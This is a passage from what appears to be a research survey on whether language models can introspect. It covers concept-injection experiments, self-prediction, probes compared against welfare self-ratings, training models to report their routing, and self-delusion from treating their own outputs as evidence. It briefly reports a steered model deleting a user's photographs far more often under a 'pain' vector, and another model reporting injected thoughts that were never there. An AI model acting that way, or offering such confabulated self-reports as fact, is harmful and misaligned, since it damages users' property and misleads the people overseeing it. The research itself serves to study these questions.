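Many models that correctly report an injection then name the wrong concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two much larger open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections but identified the concept in only 13.9%. Llama detected 31.7% and identified the concept in 12.9%. These rates leave out incoherent replies. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

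"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, with no visible relation to the injected concept. If detection involved access to the concept, we would expect at least some near misses, such as "bakery" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then fill in the content by other means. A model may guess correctly simply because the vector makes it more likely to say the word.

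Lederman and Mahowald tested this by separating detection of an injection from identification of the injected concept. In Lindsey's prompt, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok." before the question. They replaced "Ok." with the injected word, such as "Bread." This raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, and detection by up to 11.4. They also tried stopping the injection before the model began its reply, and correct identification dropped sharply. This suggests that naming the concept depends on the vector still pushing the model towards the word.

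The strongest contrary evidence is in *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers injected a vector for one of nine concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model during an earlier turn, removed it, and asked the model to pick the concept from a shuffled, numbered list. The model's probabilities for the numbers, read a few layers before the output, carried up to 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a maximum of 3.17 (log₂ 9). Because the order of the list kept changing, a correct number can't be explained by the injection simply making the model more likely to say a word such as "death". The model never identified two of the concepts, cats and bread. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Lederman and Mahowald's point that such a result may show only that the concept persists in the activations, not that the model recognises it as injected.

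### A general shift towards "yes"

An injection might disturb a model in a way that makes it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tests this on Llama 3.1 8B by comparing how much an injection raises the model's score for "Yes" over "No" on the question about injected thoughts and on factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999, so a rise in "yes" answers from this model is not evidence that it detected the injection.

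The pattern is less simple in larger models. Lindsey's control questions revealed no general shift in Opus 4.1, and Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of one in their models. But when they made the control questions more similar to the original one, the injected Qwen model sometimes agreed to absurd claims. At one layer and strength, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it also reported an injection in another model as often as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald base their case for real detection on the layers where the model reported its own injection clearly more often. Even there, part of the raw detection rate probably comes from a tendency to agree with strange suggestions.

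The ten-token task from Zou and colleagues is a better answer to this objection. A shift towards "yes" could make a model report some position instead of "none", but it wouldn't help the model choose the right one.

### Prompts that look like injections to the model

Even a model with no bias towards "yes" might be reporting something broader than an injection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that in Lindsey's design, "someone changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. A model that detects only that its state is unusual would therefore get the same score as one that detects interventions on its activations.

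To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations unchanged and told the model, in text before the question, that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had roughly reproduced Lindsey's result, with few false positives and a fair rate of detection. But when given a choice between "injection" and "no injection", both models also frequently labelled the gaslight trials as injections.

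A model may call the prompt an injection because it has no better option, so Singh and colleagues also ran a version with a third answer for manipulation through the text. Llama then performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also reproduced much of Lindsey's result but failed the three-answer version. Consistent with this pattern, *Latent Introspection* found that Qwen did about as well when the prompt falsely described a retraining of its weights as when it correctly described an injection.

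Singh and colleagues' conceptual objection goes further. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain length. It could detect injections reliably and by an internal route, but it wouldn't represent the state as a state of its own. For introspection in the strong sense, they require a second-order computation, one whose content is about another state of the model. They grant that even a model that passed their three-way test wouldn't thereby meet this requirement. Nor do they claim that current models have no introspective ability, only that success in Lindsey's test doesn't establish it. (Their paper also uses classifiers that see only the input to challenge a different kind of self-report experiment.)

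Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection. They count a report as introspective access if an internal change causes it by an internal route and the report doesn't merely translate the change into a word. The disagreement is partly about how much the word "introspection" should imply. A true report that "something is unusual" can meet Lindsey's first three criteria, whatever made the state unusual. But the models in the gaslight trials reported an injected thought when there was none. This more specific report fails the accuracy criterion, so it is safer to read "I detect an injected thought" as a sign that something unusual has happened than as a diagnosis of what it was.

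### Better detection through prompting and training

A model may be able to detect injections far more often with a different prompt than it does by default. In their main experiment, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues again removed the vector before the question, so the model had to rely on what remained in the stored activations. With a bare question, its probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the researchers added a document that explains how a model could access its earlier activations and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%.

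The bare question may fail because the model's last layers suppress a "yes" that earlier layers favor. When the activations of intermediate layers were projected onto the vocabulary, the injected model's probability of "yes" came close to 100% a few layers before the output, then fell in the last two or three. This resembles the suppression in Gemma, although Pearson-Vogel and colleagues haven't tested whether the same features cause it. The injection barely changed the answers to plain factual questions, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

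The best prompt asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient and included meaningless filler text. With it, the average of the model's accuracy with and without an injection reached 84%, higher than with more informative prompts. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document about introspection had the opposite effect and lowered this average from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than chance. A low detection rate under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information, and a prompt that helps one model may lower another's accuracy.

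Training can have an even larger effect. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained DeepSeek 7B to detect and name injected concepts. Before training, the model succeeded in 1 of 240 trials and wrongly reported an injection in 4 of 60 control trials. The training used 40 concepts, each injected at a single token just before the reply, along with an equal number of examples where the right reply was that the model detected nothing. On 20 new concepts, the trained model detected the injection and named the concept in 85% of trials at the lowest strength and 55% at the highest. It never falsely reported an injection in the 60 control trials. According to Macar and colleagues, a later version of this work reached up to 95.5% detection, but the training also weakened the model's refusals.

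These results show that a model can learn to include information about an injection in its reply. As Singh and colleagues point out, the training may have built a mechanism for this one task, so the results don't show that the original model had this ability but didn't use it.

### Injected pain

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested whether models report a state that matters more than arbitrary concepts like bread and volcanoes. Ferrara used a direction in activation space that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had identified as representing pain, adding it while a model read an ordinary task and wrote its answer. Ferrara then asked the model in a new turn whether anything had changed. The model could choose pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, or no change.

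An injection also changes the words a model writes, so the model might infer its state from its own answer. Ferrara therefore asked for every report twice, once while the model reread the transcript with the vector added again and once while it reread the same transcript without the vector. Only a difference between the two reports can come from the state itself.

Ferrara found almost no difference between reports made with an emotion vector present and reports made from the text alone. The tests injected pain, sadness and fear into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, and a version of the Qwen model without its trained denial of feelings. In only two of 12,960 pairs of reports, the model named the right emotion with the vector present and failed to name it from the text alone. The larger Qwen 2.5 32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials with an injection. Leaving the vector on during the question and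 the reply made little difference. At about the strength used in the original work, models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

The models' activations nevertheless contained the state when the models replied. A probe at the last token before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The state also affected decisions. When Qwen 2.5 32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain vector, compared with 16% to 29% with the sadness vector.

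"Pain" may be a poor name for what the vector represents. The vector made models write self-critical words such as "guilty", and none of 160 test completions contained a word for physical pain. A model could therefore fail to choose "pain" because the label doesn't fit, but that can't explain why the models also failed to report any change. Without the modification that removes its denial of feelings, Qwen 2.5 32B answered in all 17,640 of its reports that nothing had changed. Cacioli found a less extreme gap of the same kind between a probe on Gemma's activations and Gemma's confidence ratings.

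Ferrara also trained a small add-on to the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. The text of the training transcripts was the same in every condition, so only the activations showed which state was present. The models then reported the correct state on every task in a new set. But when Ferrara trained an add-on with some states and tested it with others, the model often reported that nothing had changed or named a similar state from its training.

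## Whether a self-report uses internal access or only the text

Ferrara asked for every report twice, once with the injected vector and once without it, because a model can often infer its state from words it has already written. Inference from text could also explain most accurate self-reports, including a low confidence rating for a question about something obscure.

Psychologists raised this possibility about people long before anyone raised it about language models. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that when inner cues are weak, people infer what they feel or believe from their own behaviour, as an onlooker would. For example, someone who notices that they always eat brown bread concludes that they must like it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) made a similar argument about the causes of behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings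 and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings, and almost all of them denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory of why anyone would act that way, and that an observer with the same theory would give the same explanation.

Explanations of this kind are sometimes right, because the theory is sometimes right. Accuracy alone therefore can't show that a report came from inside.

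### The observer a model has to beat

Privileged access is information about a model's state that the model has and an observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. To test for it, researchers compare the model M with such an observer:

advantage = accuracy of M's reports about M − accuracy of the best observer's guesses about M

In the Australia example, the model reports that it is 70% sure of Sydney. An observer who knows that many people mistake Sydney for the capital might guess the same figure. The model has privileged access only if its reports are more accurate than the observer's guesses over many questions. If they aren't, the reports may still have come from the activations, but their accuracy is not evidence that they did.

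The result depends heavily on which observer the model is compared with. A model will beat an observer that is bad at the task. But no model would have an advantage over an observer with unlimited computation and a copy of the weights, who could rerun the model on the transcript and measure its state directly. Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald therefore proposed in 2025 that a model's report should be more reliable than any a third party could produce with the same amount of computation or less. Singh and colleagues think several published successes fail this test.

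### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used a second language model as the observer. They asked a model how it would respond to a prompt, then ran that prompt in a separate context to check. They asked about a property of the response, such as its second character, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would favour the more wealth-seeking option. If they had asked for the response itself, the model could have succeeded by ignoring the question and continuing the prompt. The model also had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

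Without training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a guesser that always gives the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts from 32.6% to 49.4%. For comparison, they trained other models on the same number of examples of the original model's behaviour.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
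|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predict themselves better than the other predicts them, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A lack of examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%. For GPT-3.5, the advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

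The trained models also learned something about their answer distributions, although the training examples showed only the most likely behaviour at temperature 0 and not how likely it was. On a task where the model continues a list of animals, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average deviation between its predictions and its actual distribution from 23.0 to 8.7. Training it on another model's behaviour reduced the deviation only to 21.3.

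To test whether the models had just memorised a description of their habits, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that could predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about the model itself, and it changed the model's behaviour on other prompts too. On prompts where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, whereas a memorised description would have favoured the old behaviour.

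Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. When asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it would compute "Fuji" in one layer and extract the "u" in a later one. This would explain why the trained models couldn't beat the simple guesser on properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, because a whole story is too long to compute before the first token of the reply. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user challenged it. Llama was right about itself in 74.5% of these cases, and GPT-4o was right about Llama in 76.5%.

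Self-simulation lets a model use its internal access to report accurately on itself. Another model can't do this because its weights are different, so Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation meets the condition of privileged access. They don't count it as introspection in their strong sense, because it needs no second-order computation. It also has little practical benefit, since a user who wants to know how a model would respond to a prompt can just run the prompt, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge.

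### Grammar judgements and nearly identical models

GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data and in much of their behavior, which may make them poor predictors of each other whether or not either one introspects. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about studies in which models learn to describe activations. A model already computes with its own activation vectors, whereas another model must first learn to translate them, so the first model's advantage in describing them follows from its architecture.

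Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used much closer observers. Their 21 open models, of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, included some that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. The researchers took pairs of sentences S₁ and S₂, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure uses the probabilities the model gives to the sentences themselves:

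direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

For the prompted measure, they ask the model which sentence is better and compare the probabilities it assigns to the replies "1" and "2". They average over both orders of the sentences because a model may favour one position.

They then correlate model A's prompted preferences with model B's direct ones for every pair of models, including each model with itself. Similar models should predict each other fairly well even without introspection, and a model is most similar to itself. A model's correlation with itself would be evidence of introspection if it were higher than we would expect from the model's similarity to other models.

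Song and colleagues found no such effect. On the 294 sentence pairs where at least 5% of the models disagreed, the correlation between prompted judgements and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A model's judgements had no statistically significant tendency to track its own probabilities better than those of a variant with a different random start. When the researchers controlled for similarity between models, models predicted themselves slightly worse than expected. The judgements were mostly correct, so the models hadn't simply misunderstood the question.

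The researchers got the same result when they repeated the test with a simpler task, choosing the better of two next words, on four sets of 1,000 items. Two of the sets used nonsensical sentences or random strings of words, where any introspective ability should be easier to detect because there are no right answers that all the models could have learned.

These are null results, as Song and colleagues acknowledge and *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out. Near-twins provide a strict comparison, but they leave little room for an advantage, because a report that fits one twin's probabilities will fit the other's almost as well. The study also used no training, and the models in Binder and colleagues' experiments predicted themselves poorly before training. The two studies are therefore compatible, as a model may be able to learn to use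 its own computation in a report without doing so by default.

*Prompts and probabilities* suggests one reason why a model's prompted judgements might diverge from its probabilities. The model may judge sentences using explicit knowledge about language rather than the implicit knowledge it uses to generate text. Its judgement of a sentence could then be correct but provide little evidence about its internal probabilities.

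### Reporting decision weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report a property that nobody could guess from general knowledge. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each choosing between products of one kind, such as flats, refrigerators or holidays. Every product had five numerical attributes, and each person had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The training data contained 5,000 example choices that followed from these weights, but not the weights themselves.

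The researchers used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it was applying. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had mostly learned the preferences. Each model then reported how heavily it weighted each attribute, in a separate context where it couldn't see its choices. The reports correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 and 0.50. When the models without fine-tuning tried to give the weights, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a refrigerator didn't help them guess the weights.

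A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for people and products that weren't in those examples. It also helped with preferences the researchers hadn't instilled. For kinds of choice absent from the fine-tuning, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

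Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but they repeat an objection that Plunkett and colleagues also raise. While learning to choose flats for an imaginary buyer, the model may also have stored a fact about the buyer, such as that ceiling height matters most. It could then report this fact without using the process that makes the choices. Separate contexts prevent the model from inferring the weights it gives each feature from its visible choices, but they can't rule out a stored fact. A researcher could try to distinguish a stored fact from access to the choice process by altering that process inside the model, without further training, and checking whether the report changes too.

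Whether a model's reports of its weights show privileged access also depends on the observer it is compared with. An observer who sees only the conversation containing the report has no way to know the weights, so the model has privileged access by that comparison, but not when the observer can ask it for many choices and estimate the weights by regression, as Plunkett and colleagues did. The reports may still be useful then, since asking once takes fewer queries than collecting enough choices for a regression.

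### Predicting labels made from activations

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, asked about activations rather than behaviour. Their method resembles neurofeedback, in which people see a live signal from their brain and learn to regulate it. In the prediction version, the model sees example sentences with labels and has to label a new one. The labels come from its own activations h, which the researchers project onto a chosen direction w:

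s = w · h

Ji-An and colleagues sort the values of s into two groups and use the group as the label. The sentences describe everyday actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or hate her. In some tests, w is the direction that best separates ethical from unethical actions, and in others it is a principal component, one of the directions along which the activations vary most. Llama 3.1 8B predicted both kinds of label better than chance, which they took as evidence that it can monitor its activations.

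A label computed from activations may still be easy to guess from the sentence. If w separates ethical from unethical actions, the model can predict the label from whether the sentence describes bad behaviour. Singh and colleagues therefore randomly reassigned the ethical labels before computing w. The new direction was arbitrary, but it still gave every sentence a definite value of s, so a model with access to its activations could in principle have predicted the labels. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

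For the principal components, small classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. The classifiers were trained only on the vectors that enter the first layer, which represent the words before the model has processed them in context. Llama 3.1 70B gave similar results.

Equal accuracy shows that a model could do this well without privileged access, but it doesn't show that the model and the classifier use the same information. The collapse with arbitrary directions is stronger evidence against access, but it isn't conclusive. An arbitrary direction may have little influence on what the model computes later, so a model that can report more important states might still fail. Singh and colleagues accept that a different version of the task might pass the test.

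They found the same problem in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), a study of conflicting beliefs. Its prompts contradict something the model has learned, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. The researchers measure how strongly each answer, Paris or Rome, is present in the activations across layers. They sort these strengths into three levels, and the model must predict the level after seeing 30 labelled examples.

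Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the initial vectors for two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier's accuracy was 0.57 for the true answer's level and 0.50 for the false one's, compared with 0.48 and 0.42 for the model itself. For Llama 3 70B, the classifier scored 0.50 and 0.55 and the model 0.46 and 0.54. How often a name occurs in training text may explain much of the classifier's accuracy, because models recall facts about common names more reliably. The results show that the names contain enough information for the task, but the comparison with the model isn't fair because the classifier learned from 450 examples rather than 30.

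Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the false answer and found that the model's predictions shifted in the expected direction. Singh and colleagues reply that the same shift would occur if the model computed its prediction from the names, since the injection would alter that computation too. An intervention can show that a representation affects the output without showing that the output is a report about that representation.

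### Ratings before and after the question

Some developers ask models to rate their own wellbeing as part of welfare assessments. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared models' self-ratings with probes for four states, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They tested eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, using 100 ten-turn conversations per model. At every turn, they asked for a rating from 0 to 9, then removed the question and answer so they couldn't influence later turns.

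To build the probes, they compared the model's activations when it was instructed to behave, for example, happily or sadly. To check the probes without using ratings, they shifted activations along a probe's direction and had a separate model judge which of two responses was meant to be happier, more interested and so on. Its median accuracy was 82%.

Over the ten turns, the average ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe scores for the same states fell. Within a turn, the rating was also only weakly related to the probe score measured during the model's previous response. Even in the combinations of model and state where the relation was positive and statistically significant, the probe score explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in the ratings. When Martorell and Bianchi instead measured the probe score as the model started to answer the rating question, it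 explained an average of 13.6%.

The rating question itself seems to cause this difference. Probe scores at the start of the model's answer to the question differed from those at the start of its next ordinary reply by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Asking about the length of the previous response, without mentioning feelings, had an equally large effect.

The question can only change activations that come after it, such as those where the model produces the rating. The model could still use attention to retrieve earlier activations, as Gemma apparently does when it rates its confidence in an answer, but there is little sign of that in these ratings. A researcher who uses them to study the model's state during the conversation is therefore mostly measuring a state that the question helped create.

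The ratings depend partly on the model's activations, not only on the text. Shifting the activations along a probe's direction, with the conversation unchanged, moved the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. The average effect was 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state. But the ratings are not specific to the state they are supposed to report. The rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and about 8 would be expected by chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating was related far more strongly to the interest probe than to the wellbeing probe.

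The ratings changed little when the researchers asked how the user seemed instead of how the model felt. This would make sense if the ratings mostly reflected the general tone of the conversation, which an outsider can see equally well. Larger models' ratings were neither more closely related to the earlier state nor more specific.

### Training a model to report its own computation

A probe for wellbeing is an interpretation of a model's activations, and there is no independent measurement of the model's wellbeing to check it against. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) avoids this problem by training models to report quantities that a computer can measure exactly. The title refers to proprioception, the human sense of where one's limbs are, which other people can check by looking.

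Geiping's main example concerns mixture-of-experts models. Many layers in these models contain a set of small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. A typical question is which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat" in the previous message. Other questions concern the model's predictions at that word, such as the most likely next token other than the one that followed, or the entropy of the probabilities. A third group concerns intermediate predictions, which researchers obtain by applying the model's output matrix to activations from an earlier layer. This technique, called the logit lens, shows roughly which token the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

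Geiping sets three conditions for a report to count as proprioception. The state must exist independently of the report, it must not be directly visible in the text, and a natural change in the state must change the report even if the text stays the same. The third condition excludes a report that merely retrieves a stored fact.

The training labels have to come from the model's current weights, because each training step changes the weights and can change which expert the router selects. If a developer collected the labels in advance, many would soon describe states that no longer occur. The model couldn't learn to produce these outdated labels by reading its own activations, so it could only reduce its error by guessing them from the text. Geiping therefore takes every label from the same forward pass that the training step uses to compute the error. The first stage of training uses fixed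 templates. In the second, the model writes its own responses and answers questions about them, with the weights updated after each step.

Even with current labels, a model could learn which expert usually handles the word "cat" and always give that answer. To discourage this, Geiping keeps a table of the most common label for each combination of token, layer and question. When the table gives the right answer, the example counts for only a tenth as much in training. The model therefore learns mainly from cases where the context led to a less common label.

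The table below gives results for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which has 32 experts in most of its layers. Geiping trained a separate version for each group of questions. The last column covers only the cases where the lookup table is wrong.

| Question about a token | Lookup table | Trained model | Trained model where the table is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked expert | 19.0% | 62.8% | 44.7% |
| Leading expert's share of the routing weight | 5.6% | 8.4% | 11.8% |
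| Most likely next token that didn't follow | 14.1% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 21.8% | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Ranked prediction at an intermediate layer | 2.3% | 13.9% | 3.7% |
| Layer from which the top prediction stays the same | 40.2% | 42.1% | 34.0% |

The model learned to report some of these quantities well and others hardly at all. A version trained only to name the highest-ranked expert reached 70.5%. Models from other families, including one with 256 experts per layer, also learned to report their routing to some extent.

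The lookup table is a weak observer, however, because it considers only one token at a time. A different language model could read the whole passage and might guess the entropy or the alternative token quite well, since models trained on similar text make similar predictions. The routing result is more convincing because expert numbers are arbitrary, so another model's routing wouldn't help predict them. But routing still depends on the text, and an observer with enough examples could learn part of the pattern. Geiping's conditions allow for this, as they require only that the state isn't directly visible.

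Geiping also changed the routing from outside, a kind of intervention the models had never encountered in training. After the second stage of training, their reports still matched the altered routing more often than chance, except when a completely random expert replaced the highest-ranked one. This suggests that the reports depend partly on the routing itself. But altering the routing also alters everything the model computes afterwards, so both successes and failures in this test are hard to interpret.

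Learning to report the entropy at a single token evidently doesn't teach a model to judge whether its answer is right. After the model was trained on questions about its output probabilities, the AUROC of its confidence on trivia questions was 0.747, compared with 0.782 before. The training also didn't improve its performance on Binder and colleagues' questions about its own behaviour. General abilities were mostly preserved, but the version trained on intermediate predictions answered only 39.0% of the trivia questions correctly, down from 68.5%.

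Numerical noise provides an especially good test of whether a self-report uses internal access. When two experts are nearly tied, rounding differences between a single run and a batched one can decide which of them the router ranks first. The text is identical in both runs but the routing differs, so an observer who sees only the text can't tell which expert came first. When Geiping tested the trained model on these cases, it usually named one of the two tied experts, but its choice between them was essentially a guess.

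For the main model, this noise usually affects fewer than 1% of routing decisions, so the failure barely lowers overall accuracy. However, the model does fail Geiping's third condition when the text is no help at all. A model that inferred its routing from the text would fail this way, but so would one that read the router's scores too imprecisely to separate two almost equal values.

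## What should happen to a belief when a model reads its own outputs

A model may have only limited access to its activations, but every token it outputs joins its context and influences later predictions, just as a user's tokens do. In the Australia example, a random draw turns a probability of 0.7 into the word "Sydney". The draw adds no information about Australia, so reading the word shouldn't make the model more confident that Sydney is the capital. But in the text that models learn from, a sentence naming a capital usually comes from somebody who knows it, so a model that learns to predict such text will learn to treat the sentence as evidence.

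### A guess that becomes evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with a game called prize-or-frog. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records of the expert's games, which show the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

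Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box somebody opens. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × ½) / ½ = 1

This inference is correct for the expert, who would have opened box 2 if the prize had been there. Now the model plays by imitating the expert. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then conditions on its own choice as it would on the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in the box it picked, when the real probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

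Their remedy is to treat the model's choice as an intervention, which causal theory writes as do(a). The model chose without knowing θ, so its choice was equally likely wherever the prize was:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The belief stays at ½ until the box is open. In general, the remedy removes the factor P(a | θ) from the calculation and keeps the evidence from what happens afterwards, so a model can learn from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

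Self-delusion can even outweigh evidence that the model's choice was wrong. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, an expert plays the best of five slot machines 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out on 75% of plays and the others on 25%. Suppose a model gives each machine a 20% chance of being the best, plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it conditions on its choice, the choice multiplies the odds of machine 3 against any other machine by six (0.6 / 0.1), while the loss only divides them by three. The probability that machine 3 is the best therefore rises to 33%. If the model instead treats its choice as an intervention, it updates only on the loss, and the probability falls to about 8%.

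The researchers simulated three runs of twenty rounds with each method. Two of the three runs that conditioned on the model's choices settled on a wrong machine, and in one of them the model played that machine nineteen times for five wins. In all three runs with interventions, the model was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

### Hidden knowledge in written text

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to language models. Suppose a model is asked about a research paper, doesn't know who wrote it and guesses "Maxwell". The context now contains a statement that Maxwell wrote the paper. People who write such statements have usually seen the paper, so the model may infer that Maxwell is the author and base the rest of its answer on that. Using a larger model or training it on more human-written text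 wouldn't solve the problem, because the inference is correct for such text.

When a model treats its own outputs as evidence, the size of the error depends on how much relevant information its context lacks. For example, if the prompt includes a paper's title page, the model's guess about who wrote the paper adds no information. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible when the model's observations are informative enough, and larger when they are ambiguous and the model can't gather more. Researchers can test whether real models make this mistake by placing a model's earlier errors in its context.

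Telling a model to ignore everything it has written wouldn't work either. If it names a character Maxwell in a story, later sentences should treat that as the character's name. Ortega and colleagues make this point with a version of their game in which the choice of box determines where the prize is, so even an intervention should move the belief to 1. The correct update depends on whether the fact existed before the model wrote about it, which may not be clear from the words alone.

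A model's text can also affect its predictions about who is writing. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose. Among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win. A model that learns from these players and has to imitate a winner therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. It chooses its first card as if a random player would choose the next two, even though after a diamond it would always play two more diamonds and win.

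### Factual and counterfactual training

A standard language model has no separate way to mark a token as its own intervention, so it has to learn in training to distinguish its actions from its observations. Ortega and colleagues propose using different error signals for the two.

Factual teaching is used for observations. The model predicts what will happen next, the world produces an outcome o, and the model receives a penalty of −log P(o). Predicting the next token of an existing document works this way.

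For actions, the training method is counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what the expert would do, then samples an action, which goes into the history. An expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals the ideal action ā, and the penalty is −log P(ā), where P(ā) is the probability the model gave to that action. The action the model sampled is not penalised.

Suppose a model playing prize-or-frog picks box 1 and has to choose again before anyone opens it. In records of the expert, the second choice always matches the first, so a model that learned only from those records would repeat its first choice. With counterfactual teaching, the expert names box 1 and box 2 equally often, whatever the model picked, so the model learns not to base its second choice on its first. When the box is opened, the model also learns from factual teaching that its choices lead to a frog as often as to a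 prize.

The method requires an expert who can respond to the model's own actions during training, so a fixed set of recordings isn't enough. If the model picks box 2 where the recorded expert picked box 1, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and a different recording in which the expert picked box 2 may come from a game where the prize was in a different box. Ortega and colleagues left this problem open. A chat model would also need to learn two versions of every token, because the same word is an observation when the user writes it and an action when the model does.

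Douglas and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes self-delusion without an expert. The new training data pairs choices the model made without hidden knowledge with their real outcomes, so the model learns that its choices aren't evidence. But Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's text to its training data will only confirm its errors. Both claims can be true, because retraining helps when the data includes feedback from the world. Without such feedback, another document that names Maxwell as the author makes the error look better supported.

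### Drift without new evidence

Outside a simple game, researchers usually don't know what the correct belief is, but they can still check whether a model's beliefs fit together over time. Let bₙ be the probability that a model gives to an answer after n of its own outputs. The martingale property requires that

E[ bₙ₊₁ | the first n outputs ] = bₙ

Any output may change the belief, but the possible changes must average to zero. The expected belief after any number of further outputs therefore equals the present one.

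Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4. It samples an answer, reads it and estimates the probability of A again. If the new estimate is 0.7 after A and 0.45 after B, the expected belief is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.60

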